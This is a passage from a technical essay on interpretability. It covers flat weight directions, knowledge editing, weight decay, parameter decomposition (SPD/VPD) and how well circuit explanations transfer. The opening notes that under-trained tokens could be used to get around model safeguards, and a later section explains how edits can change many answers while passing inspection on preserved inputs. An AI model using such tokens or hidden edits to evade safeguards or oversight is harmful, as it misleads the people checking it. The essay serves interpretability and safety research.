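OpenAI's models before GPT-4o responded to many of these tokens with invented text, and then couldn't tell the original token from their wrong answer, or fell into repetition. Land and Bartolo warn that attackers could use such tokens to get around a model's safeguards. *Addressing Tokenization Inconsistency in Steganography and Watermarking Based on Large Language Models* (2025) reports that earlier work found these tokens also produce unusual attention patterns and unusual activity in the middle layers.

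*Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) also attributes the problem to tokens that occur too rarely in training to acquire stable embeddings. An explanation based on the training distribution could leave these embeddings out and still be perfectly accurate on D. It would then not cover what happens when a user pastes one of these tokens into a prompt.

### Writing new facts into flat directions

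Under-trained tokens are usually accidents, but researchers also use flat directions deliberately to change what a model does on some inputs while preserving its behaviour on others. For example, suppose we want the two-weight network to output 4 instead of −3 on (1, −1), without changing its outputs on D. We can add 3.5 to the first weight and subtract 3.5 from the second, which gives weights (5.5, 1.5). The outputs on (1, 1) and (−1, −1) are still 7 and −7, and the output on (1, −1) is now 5.5 − 1.5 = 4.

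*AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) uses the same idea to edit facts in language models. It treats a weight matrix W in an MLP layer as a memory. An activation vector k, called a key, encodes a subject and a relation, such as "The latest Olympic Game" and "was held in". The product Wk encodes the answer, such as "Paris". Adding a change Δ to W leaves the answer for that key the same if Δk = 0, because then (W + Δ)k = Wk.

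The method collects keys from 100,000 facts in Wikipedia, finds the directions in which these keys hardly vary, and restricts each edit to those directions. If the eigenvalues for those directions were exactly zero, the edit would not change the matrix's output for any of the 100,000 keys. In practice eigenvalues are rarely zero, so Fang and colleagues counted any direction with an eigenvalue of 0.01 or less as unused.

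After 2,000 edits to LLaMA 3 8B, the success rate on the new facts rose from 7.9% to 98.9%, while the score for leaving other facts unchanged fell from 89.5% to 67.9%. The best of the other editing methods tested scored 61.4% on that second measure, so avoiding directions that matter for stored facts seems to help, but the protection is limited. The other facts may have depended on directions that the Wikipedia sample hardly used, and edits along directions with small but nonzero eigenvalues may have changed the model's answers. The experiment doesn't separate these causes.

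Several later methods use curvature in a similar way. *Moir* (2026) points out that the edits of Fang and colleagues depend only on statistics of the activations entering a matrix. *CrispEdit* (2026) instead uses K-FAC, which also takes account of how the output responds. Their guarantees still have limits:

- *PLATE* (2026) proves that if a family of weight changes is only approximately perpendicular to what an old task uses, perpendicularity alone can't reduce the worst-case damage to zero.
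- *CurvDelta* (2026) gives a bound on the damage that holds only near the original weights and depends on the size of the change as well as the curvature.
- *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) notes that low curvature guarantees nothing once a change is too large for the quadratic approximation to hold.

Editing is strong evidence against assuming that flat directions do nothing. Someone who examined an edited model only on inputs whose answers the edit preserved would find no change, even though thousands of the model's other answers had changed.

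### Finding inputs that D leaves undetermined

Outputs are more uncertain on some inputs outside D than on others. In the two-weight network example, D doesn't include (3, 3), but any weights that sum to 7 give 21 on it. On (1, −1), the output could be anything. An older method called local ensembles makes this distinction for trained networks.

Madras, Atwood and D'Amour (2019), in *Detecting Extrapolation with Local Ensembles*, treat a network as extrapolating when many different predictions are equally consistent with its training data. Their method estimates how much the prediction on a new input would vary across many copies of the network, each moved along flat (low-curvature) directions. It does this without making the copies, by calculating the gradient of the network's prediction on that input and measuring how much of the gradient lies in the flat directions.

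The score is easy to calculate for the two-weight network because the gradient is the input. The table compares the score with the outputs of three networks that behave identically on D.

| Input | Score | Output with (2, 5) | Output with (3.5, 3.5) | Output with (7, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | 0 | 21 | 21 | 21 |
| (2, 1) | 0.71 | 9 | 10.5 | 14 |
| (1, −1) | 1.41 | −3 | 0 | 7 |

Doubling the score doubles the spread between the outputs. In experiments, Madras and colleagues used the method to detect out-of-distribution inputs and misleading correlations, and to choose useful new training examples. *Hessian-based toolbox for reliable and interpretable machine learning in physics* (2021) later adopted the method for physics and gave the same reason, that moving along flat directions can still change predictions on inputs from another distribution.

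A high score means that the training data didn't determine the network's output, though the output may still be correct. The score also requires a particular input, so it can flag a given prompt but can't list the dangerous prompts in advance. Still, when someone applies a simplified description outside D, the score could provide a warning that the description lacks. A researcher who wants this warning has to keep a record of the flat directions, even if the explanation leaves them out.

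### The weight-decay defence

Bushnaq and colleagues rely on weight decay to stop free weights from affecting outputs outside the training data. Weight decay shrinks the weights a little at every training step. The training loss counteracts this for weights that matter on the training data, but the other weights should approach zero. The same is true of a diagonal flat direction, because rotating the axes of weight space doesn't change the sum of the squared weights. If an activation later varies in a direction that training never used, the network should ignore the variation.

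The two-weight network illustrates the defence well. Its output of −3 on (1, −1) comes entirely from the flat component of its weights. Suppose training continues on D with a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 0.1. Each step multiplies the weights by 1 − 0.001 × 0.1 = 0.9999. The training loss keeps the sum of the weights close to 7, but nothing protects the component along (1, −1). After n steps, the output on (1, −1) is

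−3 × 0.9999ⁿ.

After 10,000 steps it is about −1.1, and after 100,000 steps it is about −0.0001. The weights are then almost exactly (3.5, 3.5), so the simplified description is now true of the network itself. The description's prediction of 0 on (1, −1) is correct, even though D still doesn't contain that input.

If this happened in every network, leaving out flat directions would be much safer. But the defence depends on several assumptions, including that training lasts long enough. In the example, the unwanted component takes about 6,900 steps to halve. With a learning rate of 0.0001, it would take ten times as long, and the output after 10,000 steps would still be −2.7. Decay also can't remove something a developer adds after training, such as an edited fact.

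The most important assumption is that D is the whole training distribution. Suppose the training data also contain (1, −1), with −3 as the correct answer, but a researcher builds an explanation on a D without it. If that input makes up a tenth of the training data, ordinary gradient descent with the same decay settles at an output of −2.4 on it. The direction is still exactly flat on the researcher's D, but removing the direction changes the output on (1, −1) to 0. Most circuits have this problem because researchers find them on narrow tasks. Weight decay gives no reason to think that the 32 unused edges in the quotation-mark example do nothing on other Python code.

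If (1, −1) is only one in a thousand training inputs, the same calculation gives an output of about −0.12, so decay can nearly erase a rare behaviour in this simple network. Larger networks can preserve rare behaviours much better. The image classifier that reproduced 81.6% of its random labels was trained with weight decay, and the decay did not erase what the network had stored in its low-curvature directions. When Merullo and colleagues varied the decay, more of it generally separated the components that responded to memorised images more sharply from those that responded to ordinary ones.

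The defence also works best for linear dependence between activations, the kind of flatness that Bushnaq and colleagues apply it to. It works less well for synchronised neurons. In the earlier example, the network outputs ReLU(p) + ReLU(q), and p and q always have the same sign in D. If p and q are the network's two inputs, weight decay favours making both neurons compute multiples of ReLU(p + q), because this needs smaller weights. On the unseen input p = 3 and q = −1, the output would move from 3 towards 2. Weight decay would still favour some of the networks that agree on D over others, but it wouldn't make the network ignore what is new about the input.

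### Weight decay in real language models

Under-trained tokens offer a partial test, because developers have applied weight decay to embeddings in different ways. OLMo v1 was trained without weight decay on its embeddings, and those of its unused tokens did not shrink to near zero. In Pythia and GPT-NeoX, decay affected only the weights used in a given training step, so tokens that didn't appear were exempt. Their unused embeddings were small but clearly above zero. OLMo v1.7 was trained with decay on its embeddings, and those of untrained tokens were close to zero.

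This supports the mechanism Bushnaq and colleagues describe, and shows that it depends on a detail of the training code. It isn't a controlled experiment, because the models also differ in other ways. Land and Bartolo knew of no systematic comparison in recent language models, though they think the choice probably affects how much trouble under-trained tokens cause.

In the networks that classified handwritten digits, most directions that were flat on digits affected the output on some other input. This doesn't settle the question either, because changing a weight can affect the output even if its trained value is zero. If w₃ is zero, the adding network ignores its third number, yet changing w₃ would change the output on (1, 3, 5). Testing the defence requires finding the flat directions and measuring how much of the trained weights lies along them.

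Even successful decay doesn't make the behaviour easy to predict. In OLMo v1.7, whose unused embeddings had shrunk almost to zero, more than 170 of the 993 candidate tokens still failed Land and Bartolo's test. An embedding of zero doesn't identify the token the user typed, so the model has little information to use when asked to repeat it. The two-weight network outputs exactly 0 when the unseen direction is removed, because no later layers process the result. In a language model, every later layer has to process an almost blank position in the text, which is an input outside D that it may never have encountered in training.

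## Decompositions that keep the unused weights

Someone who removes the flat component of the two-weight network can no longer predict its output on (1, −1). The alternative is to keep that component and label it. The network's weights split into two parts:

(2, 5) = (3.5, 3.5) + (−1.5, 1.5).

Only the first part affects the output on (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and only the second affects it on (1, −1), so on each input the explanation marks the part with no effect as unneeded. The account of what the network does on D is as short as before, but the parts still add up to the real weights.

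Parameter decomposition tries to split whole trained networks like this. Its methods look for components that sum to the network's weights. Each component should be as simple as possible, and each input should need as few components as possible. The first version, in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, stored every component as a full set of weights, so a hundred components took a hundred times as much memory as the network.

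### Subcomponents and causal importance

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (SPD; Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) needs fewer computing resources because it splits each weight matrix into rank-one matrices, called subcomponents. A rank-one matrix is a column of numbers u multiplied by a row of numbers v. Given incoming activations a, it outputs u multiplied by the number v·a. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, so SPD can handle superposition, which was probably the obstacle for the local interaction basis.

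Every subcomponent has a causal importance g on each input. It is 0 if one can remove the subcomponent, wholly or partly, without changing the network's output, and 1 if one can't reduce it at all. Measuring this directly would take far too many runs, so small neural networks learn to predict it. The method then multiplies each subcomponent by a mask

m = g + (1 − g)r,

where r can be any number from 0 to 1. A subcomponent with an importance of 1 always stays fully on, while one with an importance of 0 can take any strength from 0 to 1.

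Ideally, the masked network would match the original for every choice of r. There are infinitely many choices, so SPD draws some at random and trains the subcomponents and the predicted importances together to keep the outputs close. It also penalises high importances, because otherwise training could give every subcomponent a high importance. SPD recovered the known mechanisms of several toy models, but the paper reports no tests on a language model.

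### Why removing everything at once is too weak a test

A simpler test would remove all the unneeded components together and check that the output stays the same. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026) shows with a counterexample why this isn't enough. The counterexample has one component for each training input, which gives the right output on that input and is marked as needed only there. One more component, never marked as needed, contains whatever is left of the original weights. This decomposition passes the simpler test perfectly, but it is only a lookup table, and one can build it without looking inside the network.

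The two-weight network shows what goes wrong. Let (7, 0) be the entry for (1, 1) and (0, 7) the entry for (−1, −1). The three components must sum to (2, 5), so the leftover component is (−5, −2). On the input (1, 1), only (7, 0) is marked as needed.

| Components left on | Output on (1, 1) |
|---|---|
| (7, 0) | 7 |
| (7, 0), (0, 7) and (−5, −2) | 7 |
| (7, 0) and (0, 7) | 14 |
| (7, 0) and (−5, −2) | 0 |

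Removing both unneeded components or keeping both gives the right output, but removing only one gives the wrong output. The split into (3.5, 3.5) and (−1.5, 1.5) avoids this problem because the second part contributes 0 on D at any strength.

The researchers therefore require that the unneeded parts be removable in any combination. They do this mainly so that they can combine explanations of single inputs into an explanation of the whole network. If two inputs need different sets of components, a network containing both sets should still give the right output on each. The lookup table fails here too, since (7, 0) and (0, 7) together give 14. The stricter requirement also catches flat directions that are harmless to remove one at a time but not together.

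### Searching for the worst ablation

Random sampling rarely produces the most damaging mask. The 2026 method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), therefore adds an adversary, an optimisation algorithm that adjusts the values of r step by step to make the masked network's predictions differ as much as possible from the original's. The adversary can't reduce a subcomponent with an importance of 1. Bushnaq and colleagues found that when they trained without the adversary, they could find masks under which the network did worse than random.

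For each weight matrix, VPD also includes a remainder, the difference between the original matrix and the sum of its subcomponents, so that the parts add up exactly to the original. Training pushes the remainder to be small, and the adversary may remove any amount of it. But its importance is defined as 0 on every input, so VPD retains these weights but can never mark them as needed.

### Results on a small language model

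The researchers trained a four-layer transformer with 67 million weights on part of the Pile, a large collection of text. They split 24 of its matrices, which hold about 28 million weights, into 38,912 subcomponents. Of these, 9,972 were live, meaning their average importance was above one millionth. At each position in the text, an average of 205 subcomponents, or 2.1% of the live ones, had an importance above zero.

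The table shows how well the model predicts new text when different parts stay on. All the altered versions leave out the remainder. The last column gives how much of its training the original model had completed when it reached the same loss.

| What stays on | Validation loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Unneeded subcomponents at random strengths | 2.84 | 26.9% |
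| Importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Importance above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11.3% |
| Each in proportion to its importance | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| Importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

About 200 subcomponents per position are thus enough for a working language model, though it is only about as good as the original was after an eighth of its training. The remainder also contributes. Leaving it out raises the loss by only 0.01, but late in training, reducing the loss by that much took nearly a fifth of the model's training computation.

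The adversary chose one set of ablations for 128 passages at once, and these ablations caused a far larger KL divergence from the original model's predictions.

| Steps the adversary took | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

For comparison, a model that gave all 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary the same probability would have a divergence of at most 10.8. After 320 steps, removing only supposedly unneeded parts makes the model much worse than that, so this decomposition fails the requirement as literally stated.

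### Six subcomponents or 150

Even this imperfect robustness makes a large difference to explanations of particular predictions. After "The princess lost", the original model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. The researchers looked for the smallest set of subcomponents that would predict "her" with everything else removed, and found a set of six. Four carry information about the princess's gender to the next position, and two respond to the verb. With just these six on, the probability of "her" rises to 0.895. The same six predict "her" after "The lady lost".

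The other subcomponents also matter for this prediction. When the adversary chose which of them to leave on, the probability of "her" fell below 0.0005. Selecting subcomponents with random ablations gave a set of 14, which failed just as badly, while selecting them with the adversary gave a set of 150. The six can produce "her" on their own, but they don't suppress other parts of the network that would predict different words.

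One might suspect that the adversary inflates the count by creating situations that never arise in the intact model. A second example suggests that it is picking up something real. In the prompt "< u , v", the model has to predict the closing bracket, and gives it a probability of 0.547. The researchers removed the relevant attention output subcomponents of the second layer at the last position:

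- In the original model, the probability dropped to 0.015.
- In the explanation with all unneeded parts removed, it stayed at about 1.
- In the explanation with adversarial ablations, it dropped to 0.021.

Only the adversarial version predicts what happens in the intact model. *Linkpost Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the researchers' announcement of the work, says that such results cast some doubt on most other methods for finding subnetworks, which use random ablations or remove as much as they can. The evidence so far comes from a handful of prompts in one small model, but it is directly relevant to explanations like the six-part one, which preserves the behaviour on its prompt and works on a neighbouring one, yet omits most of what the network uses to produce that behaviour.

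### Larger models

Whether VPD works on bigger networks is less clear. *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) compares it with the paper's own method, ASPD, on one weight matrix from each of three models. In one test, a language model saw four passages on which a component was active and one on which a different component was active, and had to pick the odd one out. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time. In another, the researchers removed the components that most affected a chosen feature of the activations and measured how confined the damage was to that feature, compared with removing random components.

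| Model | Odd one out, VPD | Odd one out, ASPD | Precision of edits relative to random, VPD | Precision of edits relative to random, ASPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 37% | 68% | 0.9 | 3.1 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 20% | 62% | 0.5 | 2.7 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 22% | 57% | 0.9 | 6.7 |

On the two larger models, VPD's components scored no better than chance on interpretability, and its edits were no more precise than random ones. Tuning may explain some of this. VPD's developers warn that a new model usually needs new settings, and they trained their own decomposition on about 13 billion tokens, while Cao and colleagues used 2 billion.

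ASPD does better partly because it has fewer requirements. It trains its components to reproduce a matrix's output on training text, but they don't have to sum to the matrix or be removable in any combination. It therefore lacks the feature that made decomposition an alternative to discarding the unused weights. Tests of whether these requirements cause VPD's difficulties gave mixed results. Adding random ablations to a related method cut its odd-one-out score on GPT-2 small from 54% to 18%, but removing the ablation training from a modified VPD also lowered its score, from 43% to 28%. Cao and colleagues still think that being able to remove components in any combination could be valuable, if a method can achieve it.

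### How much robustness is enough

The divergence of 40.2 shows that VPD is not completely robust. Its developers want more robustness than they have, but they argue that complete robustness would be too much to ask.

Their argument starts from superposition, where a network can contain more circuits than neurons if only a few are active at a time. The inactive circuits still add a little noise to the output, but some of it is positive and some negative, so it mostly cancels. Suppose 10,000 inactive circuits each contribute 0.01 or −0.01 at random. Their sum is typically about 1 in size. An adversary that removes all the negative contributions raises it to about 50, which could easily change the output. We would then have to call thousands of circuits important on an input for which the network isn't really using them.

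For this reason, Bushnaq and colleagues make the adversary use the same ablations across a batch of passages when they evaluate a decomposition. The noise differs between passages, so the adversary has to find faults that recur. They give the example of someone who wants to erase a model's knowledge of biology by removing the subcomponents that matter in biology texts. That edit is very unlikely to match the noise on an unrelated input, and if it did, it would harm the model's behaviour only on that input. But if the decomposition were systematically wrong, the edit could harm the model's behaviour on many other subjects.

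They instead propose a practical standard, under which a decomposition is robust enough if the ablations people will actually perform are unlikely to cause trouble on "any model input we care about". They admit that this isn't fully satisfying, and that they don't know how much robustness is needed to combine explanations of single inputs into an explanation of the whole. They also accept that inactive circuits are somewhat involved in computing the output. They call an explanation without these circuits "*mostly* mechanistically faithful", and usually consider the lost accuracy a good trade for a much shorter explanation.

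### What still depends on the training data

VPD's adversary chooses which weights to remove while the model runs on ordinary passages from the Pile. It doesn't search for passages on which the explanation fails. An outsider trying to make a deployed model misbehave can choose the input but can't remove weights, so good scores against VPD's adversary would be little evidence that the explanation holds on adversarial inputs.

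The importances come from the training text too. In VPD, an eight-layer transformer predicts them. Going by its published dimensions, it has roughly 540 million weights, about eight times as many as the model being decomposed. Nothing guarantees that its predictions are right on text unlike the Pile. A subcomponent that is essential at only one position in two million has an average importance of 0.0000005, so it doesn't count as live. The decomposition also leaves out the token embeddings, so it doesn't explain the weights that make under-trained tokens behave strangely.

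How the weights split also depends on the data. Since (7, 0) gives the same outputs on D as (3.5, 3.5), the split (2, 5) = (7, 0) + (−5, 5) passes every ablation test that the original split passes. But on (1, −1), its supposedly needed part gives a different output from the original's. Something similar may happen in real models. When the researchers ran VPD with different random seeds and matched each subcomponent with its closest counterpart in another run, the average similarity was 0.28, on a scale where 1 means identical and untrained subcomponents score 0.01. They suspect there may be many equally faithful decompositions. In the discussion of *Linkpost Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, one of them also says that the method couldn't separate two circuits that are always used at the same times, even though an input outside D might need only one of them.

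*Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) reports a variant that decomposes a model into useful units using only its weights. However, identifying which of those units a behaviour needs still requires choosing inputs and running the model on them.

### Which side of the argument this helps

VPD offers considerable support for distribution-relative explanations. At any one position, an explanation can omit about 98% of the live subcomponents and still reproduce much of what the model does. The noise argument gives a principled reason to leave some things out, because an account that included every inactive circuit would be longer and hardly more informative. VPD's ultimate goal is to explain whole networks, but its standard refers to the inputs people care about. For narrow investigations, the VPD paper suggests decomposing a model on a subset of the data, since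 this might take much less compute.

But accepting this standard also means accepting the main objection. In VPD, a subcomponent is unneeded only relative to a given input, and the method keeps it because it may be needed on another. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that only the behaviour on D needs explaining. The noise argument doesn't support that claim either. It shows that some harmful combinations of ablations and inputs are too rare to worry about when nobody is looking for them, but not that a weight unused on D is noise everywhere.

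Keeping the unused weights is also a weaker safeguard than it sounds. With every part switched on, a decomposition gives the right output on any input, but only because it is then the original network. The decomposition adds marks showing which parts are used, and these are least reliable on inputs unlike the training data.

Keeping the unused weights lets a researcher check whether an explanation still works on a new input, by running the model once with only the parts marked as needed and once with everything, then comparing the results. Discarding those weights rules out this check. On (1, −1), for example, running the two-weight network with only (3.5, 3.5) would leave out the contribution of the retained part (−1.5, 1.5), and the difference in results would show that the explanation has stopped working.

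## Whether explanations found on one distribution hold on another

Researchers have tested explanations of trained networks much as one can test the two-weight network's on (1, −1), by building them on one set of inputs and trying them on another. Many get worse, and there are three possible causes:

- The network uses another mechanism on the new inputs. The explanation may be right about D, but it doesn't apply to them.
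- The explanation was wrong all along. "Seven times the first number" predicts everything the two-weight network does on D, but it was never how the network worked.
- The measurement is noisy. The score might have fallen just as far on a fresh sample from D.

If the network uses a different mechanism on new inputs, that doesn't count against defenders of distribution-relative explanations, who never claimed to cover those inputs. An explanation that was wrong all along is a bigger problem, because it misdescribes the network's steps on the original distribution D too.

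### Simplified models of brackets and code

In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) trained two-layer transformers on strings of nested brackets. The strings used 20 types of bracket, nested up to 10 deep, and the models were tested on predicting closing brackets whose opening brackets were at least 10 positions back. The trained models seem to compute the nesting depth at each position in the first layer, then use an attention head in the second to find the most recent unmatched bracket at the right depth.

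The head does this by comparing queries with keys, each of which is a list of 32 numbers. The researchers recorded the keys and queries on 1,000 training strings and kept only the directions along which they varied most. With 4 of the 32 directions, the simplified model still made almost all the same predictions as the original on new strings with familiar bracket structures. On unfamiliar structures, the original model was still nearly perfect, but the simplified one often disagreed with it. The result was similar when they sorted the keys and queries into clusters and replaced each one with the centre of its cluster.

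The directions that vary most seem to capture coarse facts, such as whether the depth is odd or even, which are often enough to find the right bracket in an easy string. On strings nested more than 10 deep, the original model was right about 75% of the time. A version with 8 directions did poorly at depths 11 and 12, where the original often succeeded.

Another simplification, which requires no data to set up, made the head put all its attention on the single highest-scoring position. This version matched the original on every test set except the deeply nested strings, where it was slightly more accurate. On those strings, the original often picked out the right bracket but also gave some attention to others. Someone using this version to forecast the original's mistakes would therefore have been too optimistic, whereas the previous simplification would have made them too pessimistic.

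The researchers then trained four-layer models on Java functions and tested them on JavaScript, PHP and Go. The simplified heads agreed with the originals less often in the new languages, but not clearly less often on more deeply nested Java. Agreement fell most for a head that seems to copy names from earlier in the code, as induction heads do. Simplifying this head preserved 75% of the original model's correct predictions of repeated words in Java, but 61% in the lowest-scoring of the other languages.

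Friedman and colleagues suggest that fitting the simplification to a wider range of data might help, but that some features may matter for generalisation even though they account for little of the variation. The original models succeeded on unfamiliar structures, so it is less likely that they switched to a different mechanism on them. The simplification was probably too crude from the start, but this didn't show on familiar strings.

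This experiment also says something fairly direct about weights. Discarding a direction from the keys and queries is equivalent to multiplying the matrices that produce them by a projection, so the simplified head is the original head with altered weights. The alteration was almost harmless on familiar strings and harmful on others. (Agreement between top predictions is a looser standard than a low behavioural loss, however.)

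### Failures without any shift

An explanation that is too crude may fail even on some members of D without affecting the average much. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) looked for such failures in three published circuits. The first is for indirect object identification, in which GPT-2 Small reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". The second, also in GPT-2 Small, completes a range of years with a later year. The third, in a four-layer model, names the next parameter in the documentation of a Python function.

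For each task, the researchers combined 1,000 test prompts with 1,000 replacement prompts. They ran the model on a test prompt, replaced all values outside the circuit with those from a replacement prompt, and measured the KL divergence of the resulting prediction from the full model's prediction.

| Circuit | Mean divergence | 99th percentile | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
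| Next parameter | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Later year | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |

The indirect-object circuit did worst on an ordinary-looking prompt in which Tiffany and Sean go to a house and Sean gives a basketball to someone. The full model's top answer was "Tiffany", but the circuit's was "them". The later-year circuit did much better, and its top answer matched the model's even in its ten worst cases.

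The researchers noticed that many bad indirect-object prompts involve a kiss or a necklace, and speculated that parts of the model outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts. Six of the ten worst cases fit this idea, but the other four involve a basketball.

The choice of replacement prompts also affects the results. Five of the ten worst indirect-object cases share one replacement, in which Samuel and Adam go to a garden and Daniel gives a drink to someone. "Them" is a sensible continuation there, so the wrong answer may have come from the replacement. The circuit's original developers used replacements with the same place and object as the test prompt. With those, the mean divergence fell to 0.59 for indirect objects and 0.08 for later years. But the worst indirect-object case was still more than 15 standard deviations above the mean, so the less similar replacements account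 for only part of the problem.

Sampling noise can't explain an individual failure like the one with the basketball, because the same pair of prompts always gives the same divergence. A distribution shift also can't explain it. Either the circuit was incomplete on ordinary prompts too, or D contains prompts that the model handles in different ways.

Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso calculate that 1,049 independent samples are enough to be 95% confident that the sample's 99.5th percentile is an upper bound on the true 99th percentile. But random sampling can't bound the worst case in the same way, so a search that relies on it could miss a sufficiently rare failure.

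### Moving circuits between versions of a task

*Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) measures transfer more systematically, using 32 versions of four tasks: identifying indirect objects, adding numbers, continuing a repeated sequence, and recalling which object is in which box. It tests GPT-2 Small, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each only on tasks it could do reasonably well.

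For each version, the researchers used 600 prompts to find a circuit and 200 others to test it. Their main method, EAP-IG, uses gradients to estimate how much each connection between components contributes to the answer, and they kept the top 5% of connections. They scored a circuit by

(m_circuit − m_empty) / (m_model − m_empty),

where m is the average margin by which the right answer beats a wrong one. The "empty" model has all its components' values replaced. A circuit that reproduces the full model's margin scores 1, and one that does no better than the empty model scores 0.

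The table shows how well circuits found on ordinary two-name prompts work on altered indirect-object prompts. In each cell, the first number is the transferred circuit's score and the second is the score of a circuit found on the altered prompts.

| Altered prompts | GPT-2 Small | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra sentence | 0.61 / 0.56 | 0.85 / 0.84 | 0.83 / 0.98 |
| Passive voice | 0.55 / 0.52 | 1.02 / 1.06 | 0.90 / 0.88 |
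| Three names | 0.42 / 0.56 | 0.63 / 0.77 | 0.57 / 0.98 |
| Letters instead of names | 0.56 / 0.83 | 0.76 / 0.84 | 0.78 / 0.92 |

The passive voice made little difference, and the extra sentence mattered only in Llama. Adding a third name, or writing "Person X" and "Person Y" instead of names, made the transferred circuit perform worse in every model.

To decide whether such drops were larger than noise, the researchers resampled each set of 200 test prompts. They scored the same circuit on two resamples and repeated this 2,000 times. The noise floor was the difference in score that only 5% of the repetitions exceeded. The median floor was 5.6 points, where a point is a hundredth of the score, and the floors ranged from 1.3 to 21.9. The researchers counted a transfer as failed if the circuit scored below the target version's own circuit by more than the floor. They excluded one pair of versions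 with a floor of about 122 points, because the full model scored barely higher than the empty one and the formula therefore divided by almost zero.

| Task | Pairs that transfer both ways | One way only | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Objects in boxes | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Counting each direction separately, 100 of the 272 transfers failed, some by a large margin. On Qwen, for example, a circuit found on questions about the first of eight objects scored 0.27 on questions about the eighth, where the circuit found on those questions scored 0.93. The transfer in the opposite direction succeeded.

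The successes may be overstated, because the test doesn't penalise a circuit for scoring higher than the full model. A Qwen circuit found on lists of eight objects scored 1.98 on lists of two, so its margin over the empty model was almost twice the full model's. This counts as a successful transfer even though the circuit clearly doesn't match the full model.

The noise floor accounts for the choice of test prompts but not for the choice of prompts used to find the circuit. When the researchers found circuits on two separate halves of the same version's prompts, the two circuits shared only 58% of their combined connections. The figure was 30 to 48% for the seven pairs of versions where transfer failed in both directions, and would be 2.6% for random circuits. Part of the difference between two versions' circuits may therefore come from unstable discovery. Three of the seven pairs also include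 a transfer whose shortfall exceeded the floor by 2 points or less. The evidence is stronger for the switch from names to letters, where transfer failed in both directions on all three models. In GPT-2, the shortfalls were 27 and 13 points against a floor of 4.

### One circuit or several mechanisms

Rai and colleagues argue that the failures often happen because the model uses different mechanisms for different versions of a task. They first showed that a circuit can score well even when this is true. When they ran the discovery method on an even mixture of addition and box questions on Llama, it returned a single circuit that scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes. The separate circuits scored 0.92 and 0.60 on their own tasks, but the addition circuit scored −0.17 on boxes. The mixed circuit combined two mechanisms, with only 28% of its connections in both separate circuits, 15% only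 in the addition circuit and 55% only in the box circuit.

They then grouped individual prompts by which connections mattered most in each, without using the version labels. For the seven pairs that failed in both directions, this mostly separated the two versions. All the indirect-object prompts and 87 to 99% of the box prompts landed in groups dominated by one version, compared with about 50% for random groups. In four of the seven pairs, circuits built from different groups clearly covered different versions, compared with only two for random groups.

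This is reasonable evidence for different mechanisms in a few cases. For the other pairs, including the 86 that transferred in one direction, the groups weren't consistently more informative than random ones. The grouping also relies on the same gradient-based estimates as the circuits, so it isn't fully independent evidence.

Some circuits were bad explanations even on the version they came from. When the researchers repeated parts of the experiment with EAP, a cruder method, 17 of its 59 circuits scored below 0.3 on that version, and four did no better than the empty model. The researchers recognise that when a circuit fails on its original version, its failure to transfer is not evidence about the model's mechanisms.

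### Circuits that survive changes to the examples

In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) attribute the failures found by uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, and by Friedman and colleagues, to overfitting. If swapping a few photographs changes the circuit found for "crocodile", the circuit probably includes components that were selected only because of the particular photographs used. To avoid this, they run a discovery method on 1,000 random subsets of the examples and keep only the components it selects almost every time.

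This comes with a guarantee. If p is the probability of deleting each example and τ is the share of runs in which a component must appear, the selection stays the same after any r additions, deletions or substitutions, where r is

log(1.5 − τ) / log p,

rounded down. The guarantee holds with 99.9% confidence. The default settings for images are p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, which give 1.17, so r is 1. Larger collections of examples allow a larger r, up to 59 in their experiments. Unlike formal verification of a fixed circuit over a range of inputs, the guarantee concerns which components the method selects, not what the network does on new photographs.

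The researchers tested transfer to new photographs separately. They found circuits for 100 classes in the image classifier ResNet-101, using photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection. They then measured how often each circuit alone recognised its class in ImageNet and in other collections.

| Test images | Full network | Ordinary circuit | Certified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 78% | 83% | 95% |
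| ImageNet-C | 57% | 72% | 92% |
| OOD-CV | 20% | 73% | 93% |
| ImageNet-A | 7% | 60% | 94% |

A faithful explanation of a network should reproduce its mistakes as well as its correct answers. On ImageNet-A, the full network is right 7% of the time and the certified circuits 94%, so they must give different answers on at least 87% of the images. The circuits are therefore mostly wrong as an account of what the network does with those photographs, although they look successful if the aim is to isolate the parts of the network that recognise crocodiles.

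The score is also easy to raise, because the researchers tested each circuit only on images of its own class. A network that labelled every image "crocodile" would score 100% on crocodiles. Removing components that favour other classes moves a circuit towards this behaviour, and accuracy did fall again when circuits became large enough to include competing features. The researchers also report each circuit at the size that gave the best accuracy on the collection being tested, and nobody can choose the size that way for a shift they haven't seen.

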